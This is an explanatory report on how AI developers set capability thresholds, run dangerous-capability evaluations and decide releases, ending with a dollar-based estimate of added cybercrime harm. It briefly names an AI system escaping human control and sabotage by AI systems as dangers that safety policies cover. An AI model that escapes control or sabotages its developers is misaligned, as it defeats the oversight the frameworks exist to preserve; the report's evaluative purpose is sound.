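# Capability Thresholds and Signed Evaluation Reports in Decisions to Deploy AI Models

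## What is a capability threshold, and what does it decide?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, set in advance, at which the developer or a regulator must act. Thresholds cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm. For example, before training a new model, a company might write down that any model able to guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon will need stronger protection than its ordinary products have. Once the model exists, the company tests for that ability and compares the result with the threshold.

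The test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. In computer security, for example, the model may try to break into a network that the testers built for the purpose. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm. Writing elegant software may not meet that definition, but supplying the one step a criminal group could not manage alone would, even if the model that did so were less skilled overall.

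Company policies cover different dangers, but most include biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development.

### From test to release

Suppose a hypothetical company has just trained a model called Larch. Some months earlier, the company published a cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can attack a well-defended corporate network without human help, from the first break-in to the theft of data. Testers now build a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and give Larch the task of carrying out the whole attack on it.

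On the first run Larch refuses, because it was trained to turn down such requests. The refusal doesn't show what the model could do for an attacker who had found a way around its training or stolen the model. So the testers use elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training. They retrain a copy of Larch so that it no longer refuses, connect it to the software that professional intruders use, and let it try twenty times. Real developers do much the same. OpenAI's policy provides for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the company regards the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

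Larch completes the attack in three of its twenty attempts. The company never wrote down how many successes would meet the threshold, so its staff have to settle that now, with a launch date approaching. They decide that three is enough.

For biology, the company instead measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. Testers can measure this by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then setting both the same task. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a trial in a physical laboratory, with 153 participants, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The two results do not contradict each other,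 because they concern different tasks, but they show that "uplift" is meaningless unless the task is specified. In Larch's case, the volunteers with the model do only slightly better. The company concludes that it has ruled out the biological threshold, meaning that it has shown, with a stated degree of confidence, that the model is below it.

The company responds to the remaining result, on cyber, with safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, such as refusals, monitoring, identity checks and security of its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. The company adds a filter that blocks requests for working attack code, suspends accounts that keep trying to get past it, and limits how many employees can access the weights. Then it hires people to try to defeat these safeguards.

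The developer must also choose a release condition, the form in which it makes the model available. The options include use inside the company, access for vetted customers, public access, and weights that anyone can download. A developer might give verified security firms a version that helps them find software flaws, and give the public a version that refuses. The choice affects which safeguards work, because filters and account suspensions are effective only while the developer keeps the weights private. A company that publishes the weights gives up most of its control over how the model is used.

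Finally, the testers write an evaluation report that records the model they tested, their methods, their results and their conclusions. Larch's report covers the version of the model, the design of the cyber range, the three successes in twenty attempts, the biology trial and the attacks on the safeguards. Developers commonly publish a form of this report as a "model card" or "system card". Someone with authority, usually a senior executive, reads the report and decides whether to release Larch, and in what form.

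### What reaching a threshold sets in motion

When a model reaches a capability threshold, withholding it from release is one of three possible consequences, and for most companies it is the last resort.

A threshold may only call for more testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes thresholds as signs that a model warrants "deeper inspection" and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. The Emirati company G42 begins with preliminary tests and moves to in-depth ones only if the first tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, committed to preparing a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once one of its models passed 50 per cent on a public programming test. Passing that score would not in itself show that the model was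 dangerous.

More often, reaching a threshold obliges the company to strengthen its safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call such promises "if-then commitments" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer adds security, controls on use and monitoring. OpenAI's policy allows the company to release a model that reaches the level it calls High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. Amazon makes a similar promise. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

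Some policies do prohibit release. Meta's 2025 policy, since replaced, came closest to the popular picture of a threshold as a ban, with a "high" level labelled "do not release" and a "critical" level labelled "stop development". Even so, at the high level Meta planned to reduce the risk to moderate, after which the ban would no longer apply. Amazon would withhold a model only if the safeguards didn't work. OpenAI reserves its strictest response for a higher level, Critical, at which it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

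Companies do not treat a capability threshold as a veto because it differs from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and size of harm rather than what the model can do. Testers measure capability with the safeguards removed, but risk also depends on those safeguards, on who can use the model, and on what else those people would need to cause harm. A very capable model with strong safeguards could pose less risk than a weaker one that anyone can download and alter. If the goal is to limit risk, a ban triggered by capability alone will sometimes block the wrong model.

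Capability is easier to measure than risk, and it has become the most common basis for thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum grants that setting limits on risk itself would be the most direct approach, and points to aviation, where regulators set acceptable rates of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI lacks aviation's long records and well-understood ways of failing, so estimates of its risk are hard to produce and harder to trust. But once safeguards are the normal response to crossing a capability threshold, the decision to release depends on a judgement that they are good enough, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating such a judgement before release.

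The threat of withholding a model has also weakened. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, has outside experts grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

### Where the practice came from

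METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. These policies change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. Each company agreed in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive) to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies were to explain how they had chosen these thresholds, give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and publish all of this in a safety framework before the next summit, in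 France in early 2025. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold.

That text refers to intolerable risk, but a note at the end lets companies define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. Most companies chose capabilities. The text sets no thresholds itself, so each company set its own.

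Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number had more than doubled within the year. METR's index of the policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no such policy, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower. Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had no policy when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026.

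The idea has nonetheless spread. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report from November, recommended evaluating models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its writing group was mainly Chinese and included contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. California and the European Union have begun to write thresholds into law and official guidance.

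METR read the twelve policies for nine common elements and counted how many contained each.

| Element of the policy | Policies that contain it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
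| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

The table counts promises, and a company can include an element without doing much about it. Nine companies set capability thresholds, but only seven promise to draw out a model's full ability when they test for them. The other two, Magic and xAI, are also the two that METR singles out for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. A numerical limit is easier to stay under if the company hasn't promised to push the model hard, even though it looks stricter than a verbal one.

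xAI's policy includes a rule of just this numerical kind. To be fit for deployment, a model must answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The figure is clear and anyone with the test could check it, but it measures how reliably the model refuses, and a model could pass while knowing a great deal. Microsoft prefers verbal thresholds because they are flexible, which also means that two careful readers may disagree about whether a model has reached one.

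This raises three questions. The first is where to set a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) judges that companies have so far set theirs ad hoc and with limited justification. The second is whether a single number, such as Larch's three successes in twenty attempts, can decide a release. The third is who vouches for that number, since the company that built the model usually also tests it, writes the report and makes the decision.

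## By what methods can a threshold be set?

The company that built Larch set its threshold at three successes in twenty only after it had seen the result. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) at Pattern Labs, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, warn against this in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*. They say that testers should be able to measure a capability threshold without great difficulty, that reaching it should make a particular kind of attack more likely, and that experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has reached it. Experts should raise any disagreements while designing the test, because a dispute does far more damage once a model is awaiting release.

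Developers and researchers have proposed four ways to set a threshold, and the same model can pass under one and fail under another.

### Working back from a limit on harm

The most direct method is to decide how much extra harm would be too much, work out how a model might contribute to it, and then identify what the model would have to be able to do. Larch's developer might start from the rule that none of its models may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Nobody can test Larch directly against a risk threshold like this, so the company has to translate it into something a model either can or can't do.

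Gekker and colleagues give an example of translating a feared harm into a capability threshold. An official deciding whether to allow an AI system to be deployed fears that software developers at, say, a power company could use it to attack their employer. The developers can already program and know the site, so help with programming or scouting the target would add little. They would have more trouble moving between machines on a guarded network without setting off alarms. A model therefore reaches the threshold if it can write malicious code that moves through the network and would very probably evade standard security software.

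Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability, because the threshold is meant to prevent harm and a capability matters only because of the harm it may lead to. Nuclear and aviation regulators already set limits on risk. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cybercrime, they would usually limit the increase in risk that AI causes. They want that increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in heart-attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in shark-attack deaths.

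Because risk is so hard to estimate, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company set risk thresholds, use them to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides about a model. The risk thresholds give the reason for the capability thresholds, but the company can act without first calculating the risk of each new model. If risk estimates became more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would give them a more direct part in the decision.

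Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world where nobody uses language models, drawing on historical frequencies, case studies and the advice of specialists. The modellers then estimate the risk with AI in use, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the same approach to crimes ranging from phishing to ransomware attacks on small firms. Wholly new dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, have no such baseline.

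The method's main weakness is that its answer may be too imprecise to use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how American regulators assess medical devices by combining the chance that a device malfunctions, the chance that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed. For rare or novel catastrophes, by contrast, an estimate has to rest on debatable assumptions and may span a very broad range. If analysts estimate that Larch adds between 0.1 and 5 percentage points of risk, they cannot tell whether it exceeds a limit of one point.

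### Matching human experts

A developer can avoid making the estimate by comparing its model's performance with people's. Few people have the skill to make a biological weapon, which limits the risk to everyone else. A model that performs as well as a trained specialist could make that skill available to anyone who asks.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, used human experts' test scores to set a threshold for help with laboratory work. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and "red lines", which call for a halt. The yellow line for troubleshooting biological procedures comes from experts' scores on two tests. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find a mistake that the test's designer has inserted into a laboratory protocol and that would make the experiment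 fail. Human experts find it 38.4 per cent of the time. ProtocolQA consists of multiple-choice questions about how to fix a procedure that has gone wrong, and experts get 79.0 per cent of them right.

The laboratory converted both figures into error rates, 61.6 and 21.0 per cent, and averaged them to get an expert error rate of 41.3 per cent. A model becomes more worrying as its error rate falls, and it crosses the threshold when that rate drops below the experts' rate.

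| | BioLP-Bench, % correct | ProtocolQA, % correct | Average error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 | 41.3 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 45.1 | 64.8 | 45.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 44.6 | 63.9 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 37.0 | 69.4 | 46.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 30.3 | 73.2 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20.9 | 76.9 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 14.9 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
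| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 8.9 | 19.4 | 85.9 |

The laboratory tested 18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 21 sets of results. The average error was above 60 per cent in 14 of these and between 45 and 59 per cent in the other seven, so no model crossed the threshold. The laboratory still declined to clear the models, because it had made little effort to elicit their best performance and thought that a more determined attempt might already enable the best of them to outperform the experts.

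The averaging also hides the fact that both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the experts at finding the inserted mistakes. They stayed below the threshold only because they did worse on the multiple-choice questions, a weakness that wouldn't matter to an attacker who needs help with failed experiments.

The main weakness of a threshold of this kind is that it depends on the quality of the experts behind it. For BioLP-Bench, an expert was someone with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some laboratory experience. If these experts had found eight percentage points fewer of the mistakes, the threshold would have been 45.3 per cent and o4-mini would have crossed it. In the same report, the expert score on a test of hazardous biological knowledge comes from just two people, and every model beat it, even the small Qwen model that came last. Yet the laboratory cites earlier studies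 in which models that did well on that test gave people no significant uplift over the internet. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that comparisons between people and models will not mean much until researchers measure human performance more carefully and report their methods.

A threshold at expert level is also arguably too late. Raman and colleagues would set it well below that, perhaps halfway, especially for models with downloadable weights, which the developer can't take back. If halfway means half the experts' score, DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, had already passed it on both tests. The February 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers five areas of risk but not biology.

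### Comparing with what people already have

Many developers compare a model with other technology, reasoning that they should consider only the harm their own model adds, called marginal risk. By this reasoning, withholding a model protects nobody if a search engine already gives an attacker the same help. European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones.

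The simplest comparison is with an earlier model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that if a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one the developer has already judged safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new model is safe enough too. If the new model is instead about as capable as one that the developer made safe with particular safeguards, the developer can use those safeguards again. Both comparisons take little effort because they need only standard tests.

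Other developers compare the model with what an attacker could already use. Amazon's policy refers to help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Microsoft also considers currently available open-weight models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, covers the thirteen organisations that had published a policy by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

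Such a baseline can rise with each release, allowing small increases in risk to accumulate. Suppose that novices with only the internet complete some dangerous procedure 5 per cent of the time, and that a developer will release any model that raises this by no more than two percentage points. If the developer always compares its models with the internet alone, it cannot release one that raises the success rate above 7 per cent. If it compares each model with the one before, five models in a row can each add two points and meet the rule, bringing the success rate to 15 per cent. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies this danger in baselines that include existing AI models, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope, and a worse one for open-weight models,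 because attackers permanently keep access to each model released that way.

Competitors make the drift harder to control, since a single careless company can lower the standard for all the others. OpenAI's policy tries to guard against this by setting conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival. The company must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know this much about someone else's model. Even if it could, relaxing its safeguards might still add risk, because an attacker might not have heard of the rival's less protected model, or might do more damage with both models than with either alone. Koessler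 and colleagues warn that if companies take into account the models they expect competitors to release, each could justify being reckless on the grounds that the others will be.

Freezing the baseline at the tools available in a given year, such as 2023, would stop the drift, but the comparison would become more artificial each year as fewer real attackers use only those tools.

### Fixing the scores in advance

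The last method is to require the model to score below set limits on a list of tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example draft of such a policy for developers some way behind the leaders. It lists well-known tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and others for dangerous abilities, including both of the biology tests that the Shanghai laboratory used. METR left the limits blank for each company to fill in, and advised setting them well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024.

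The company tests a model more fully if the model reaches any score on the list or has had special training on chemical or biological data. The company then adopts whatever safeguards the results show are needed, and halts development and deployment if it cannot put them in place. Reaching a listed score does not by itself block a release.

Requiring every score to be low is stricter than averaging the scores. If a company had filled in the blank thresholds with the experts' own scores, o4-mini's BioLP-Bench result alone would have made it fail. The Shanghai laboratory averaged the same results and placed the model on the safe side of its threshold.

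Fixed scores do very well on two of the three things that Gekker and colleagues ask for. They are easy to measure, and they leave no room for dispute over whether a model has exceeded them. They do badly on the third, a connection to a real attack. METR's draft describes simple benchmarks as only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities, and no particular amount of harm corresponds to a score such as Magic's 50 per cent. Fixed scores also become outdated. A list based on the best models of early 2024 would now catch nearly every new model, so it would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Fixed scores therefore work best as METR uses them, as a cheap first screen for deciding when a model needs closer examination.

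### Who should choose the acceptable level of harm?

None of these methods can determine how much harm is acceptable. Whoever sets the threshold at one percentage point, expert level, or a score of 40 makes that choice, even if they don't think of it that way. At present, that person usually works at the company that wants to release the model.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), the Berkeley researchers Newman, Raman and colleagues argue that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, because the risks fall on everyone. Governments do not let food and drug manufacturers be the sole judges of their own products, because manufacturers have an interest in the answer. The researchers want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds and check compliance with them. They do not count the industry's joint bodies as independent,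 since the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' money.

In their white paper, Raman and colleagues propose that researchers and civil society assess how severe the wider harms to society could be, regulators set the acceptable level, and developers keep their models within it. Developers would also remain responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophic events. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate body to set limits on risk, though they ask companies to start setting them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define such thresholds themselves.

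One of companies' two main arguments for keeping thresholds adjustable is that the science is young. The Frontier Model Forum describes its account of testing methods as a snapshot of a rapidly advancing field, and companies also have to write policies for capabilities that have not yet emerged. A rule that named particular tests in 2024 would be a poor one today.

The other concerns competition. Anthropic's policy in 2025 said that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, relaxing Anthropic's own safeguards would add only a little risk. Google DeepMind's policy says that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. Williams and colleagues add that a company may not want to be alone in spending time and money on safeguards, a motive that none of the policies states.

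The first argument is a good reason to let developers change their tests and scores as methods improve, but companies need it to support more than that. Better benchmarks will not settle how many deaths or how much damage the public should have to risk. The argument from competition, if anything, supports regulation, because if a safeguard works only when every developer adopts it, someone has to be able to make them all adopt it. Anthropic came close to conceding this in its policy, where it promised to press the US government to act if it ever relaxed its safeguards because of competition.

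A legislature has a stronger claim than a regulator to decide what risks the public should bear, because voters can remove its members. But it is slow, and unlikely to revise a list of test scores twice a year. The law should therefore state the level of harm, and a regulator should translate it into capabilities and update the translation. The regulator would face the same rough estimates that led Koessler and colleagues to rely on capability thresholds. It would have to set the thresholds cautiously, as Raman and colleagues recommend, and would hold back some models that were safe.

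## How is a cyber threshold chosen?

Cyberattacks are probably the easiest to study of the dangers that companies set thresholds for. Criminals carry them out every day, so researchers can estimate how much damage they do without AI, and testers can build a network and let a model attack it without hurting anyone. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still disagree about when a model's skill at hacking should oblige them to act.

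### What the companies have written down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High, the lower one, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only the goal. OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026).

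Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier of thresholds for some dangers, to catch harm that is significant but not severe, but it did not add one for cyber.

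Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In 2025 it wrote that help with sophisticated, destructive attacks could pose serious risks, but that it did not yet know where to set a threshold or which safeguards to require. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, dropped the subject, and version 3.4 (2026) still sets thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, but it has not committed to act on the results. It may have left out a cyber threshold partly because it reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems.

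| Company and level | What a model must do to reach it | Compared with | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Not stated | Secure the weights, and add safeguards before outside release and large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | Not stated | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
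| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI | Secure the weights, and judge the remaining risk acceptable before outside release |
| Anthropic | No threshold | – | – |

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, while DeepMind's concerns the resulting effects in the world, so a model can reach one company's threshold without reaching the other's. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier, could break into well-protected corporate networks unaided, but each attack cost more in computing than a thief could hope to steal. Larch would reach OpenAI's High threshold, but it might never reach DeepMind's because hardly any criminals would use it.

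Suppose that another model cannot carry out an attack, but writes such convincing fraudulent emails that losses to fraud double. The model may still fall short of High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High wording vague and objects that it depends on the word "automating", when AI could greatly help human attackers well before it automates their work. However, OpenAI lists automation as only one way to remove a bottleneck, so it could count the fraudulent emails as High. The commentary also considers the Critical threshold extremely high, although OpenAI placed its model Astra there within a year and a half, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

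Testers can directly check whether a model meets a threshold that describes a capability, but a company that words its threshold as DeepMind does needs a way to estimate damage from test results.

### Putting attacks into dollars

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues try to express both kinds of wording in one unit, dollars of expected harm a year. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack and give each type three numbers. Attack volume is the number of separate attempts in a year. Success probability is the chance that an attempt works. Harm per success is the damage, in dollars, when one does. Multiplying them gives the harm to expect from that type of attack in a year:

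expected harm = attack volume × success probability × harm per success

The researchers do this for a world without AI and again for one in which attackers have the model, subtract the first figure from the second, and add up the ten differences:

added harm = the sum, over all types of attack, of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their account details, is one example. Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10 per cent succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then suppose that the public can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In this scenario, attackers make 20 per cent more attempts, or 16 million, and 12 per cent of the extra attempts succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. The existing attackers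 carry on as before, so the $80 billion is the same with or without the model and doesn't count towards the harm it adds.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year | Success, % | Harm per success | Baseline, $ billion | Extra attempts, % | Their success, % | Added harm, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for accounts | 80 million | 10 | $10,000 | 80 | 20 | 12 | 19.20 |
| Common malicious software | 20 million | 10 | $20,000 | 40 | 15 | 12 | 7.20 |
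| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 17 | $250,000 | 85 | 15 | 20 | 15.00 |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20 | $550,000 | 55 | 10 | 30 | 8.25 |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50 | $4 million | 100 | 10 | 60 | 12.00 |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50 | $4 million | 50 | 10 | 60 | 6.00 |
| Unknown flaws, well-protected targets | 2,500 | 20 | $50 million | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0.06 |
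| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10 | $500 million | 35 | 5 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 10 | $3 billion | 18 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| National-scale attacks | 12 | 10 | $10 billion | 12 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 500 | | | 67.90 |

The first four rows, mostly attacks by low-skilled criminals, account for nearly three-quarters of the added harm. The last four rows together add only about $250 million. The researchers assume that AI leads unskilled newcomers to try these attacks and that nearly all of the newcomers fail.

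### Allowing for how the company releases the model

The $67.9 billion figure applies to a model that anyone can use through a public service. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a number that reflects how useful the model would be to attackers. The multiplier is 1 for public access and 2 for downloadable weights, because attackers can copy a downloadable model, remove its safeguards and build it into their own tools.

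| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 135.8 |
| Public access | 1 | 67.9 |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Inside the company only | Close to 0 | Under 0.01 |

The multiplier for vetted customers rises from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most skilled, because a petty criminal will rarely get through an identity check, but a hostile state can set up a front company.

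The researchers compare these totals with a reference limit of $1 billion. The figure comes from SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Since $1 billion is about 1.5 per cent of $67.9 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective exposure to the model to that share of what public access gives them. The researchers estimate that ordinary filters still leave well over half of that exposure.

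They present the 1.5 per cent as a target for auditors, who would have to check whether any real scheme for vetting customers meets it. Auditors would need to measure how often identity checks admit impostors, how often users get around the filters, how many accounts are stolen, and how well the company guards the weights. Some of these measurements may not be publicly available. Asking a developer whether it meets the target is still better than asking whether it has "appropriate safeguards", because auditors could find that it doesn't.

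### How much rests on guesses

Two parts of the calculation have an outside source. The $500 billion baseline comes from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals, and global spending on computer security. Their estimate has a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar amount in the calculation rises or falls with it. With a $100 billion baseline, public access would add $13.6 billion, and exposure would have to fall to about 7 per cent. With a $1 trillion baseline, exposure would have to fall to about 0.7 per cent. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, which would give a far smaller baseline, but many victims never report.

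The other outside figure, a 60 per cent success rate for attacks on large firms, comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed six of ten simulated attacks. Anterola and colleagues also estimate this rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4 per cent. They use the higher figure and do not explain the sevenfold gap.

Everything else is the researchers' guesswork, as they acknowledge. They chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and damages to make the ten baselines add up to $500 billion, so the dominance of phishing and fraud is an assumption rather than a finding. They also guessed how many extra attacks AI would prompt, and they cite no source for the release multipliers. They advise against using any of the numbers to decide whether to release a model.

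Some of the guesses probably make the total too low. If a model can attack without supervision, one criminal could launch thousands of attacks at once, so attempts may rise by far more than the assumed 10 or 20 per cent. The calculation also leaves out existing criminals who use the model to succeed more often. If their success rate at phishing rose from 10 to 12 per cent as well, phishing alone would add about $35 billion instead of $19 billion.

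The total hardly depends on how well the model hacks. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the researchers still get $49.9 billion, because they keep the whole estimate for phishing, fraud and the other low-skilled attacks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed two attempts in ten, they get $55.9 billion. Even the lowest of the three totals is almost fifty times the $1 billion reference, so using that reference as a limit on public access would mean holding back even models that can't complete the attack.

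The $1 billion figure in SB 53 is a poor match for the $67.9 billion baseline. It refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the baseline is a year's total, made up largely of attacks that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each. The baseline also includes firms' spending on defence, which the law does not count. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge both problems and use the $1 billion only as a rough guide to scale.

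Only the last two rows of the attack table describe attacks that cost over $1 billion each. By the researchers' figures, public access to a Mythos-level model would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of that size a year, or one every 380 years. Larch's developer, which wanted to limit the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, would approve such a model on those figures. But if the extra attackers in those two rows succeeded as often as existing ones, the model would add one such attack about every seven years. A judgement under the legal definition therefore depends on two guesses about how often the extra attackers succeed, and these guesses barely affect the $67.9 billion.

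A different limit would also change the verdict. OpenAI defines severe economic harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and $67.9 billion is less than that.

### What about help to defenders?

The calculation includes attackers' gains from AI but sets defenders' gains to zero. But a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, Mehraj reported for Reuters in November 2026 that OpenAI's researchers had used a specialised model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had begun to release fixes. OpenAI had also sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers of Linux, along with proposed repairs. An estimate of the expected harm from AI should subtract the harm that these repairs prevent.

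Anterola and colleagues accept the objection but argue that its effect is limited. They think defensive AI is most mature against phishing, email fraud and common malicious software, which also account for most of the added harm in their estimate. So they reduce the $49.65 billion from low-skilled attacks by various amounts and leave the rest unchanged. The total falls from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion if defenders cancel a quarter of the harm from low-skilled attacks, to $43.1 billion if they cancel half, and to $30.7 billion if they cancel three-quarters. Even if defenders cancelled all of it, attacks on large firms and other sophisticated attacks would still add about $18.25 billion, which is far above the reference.

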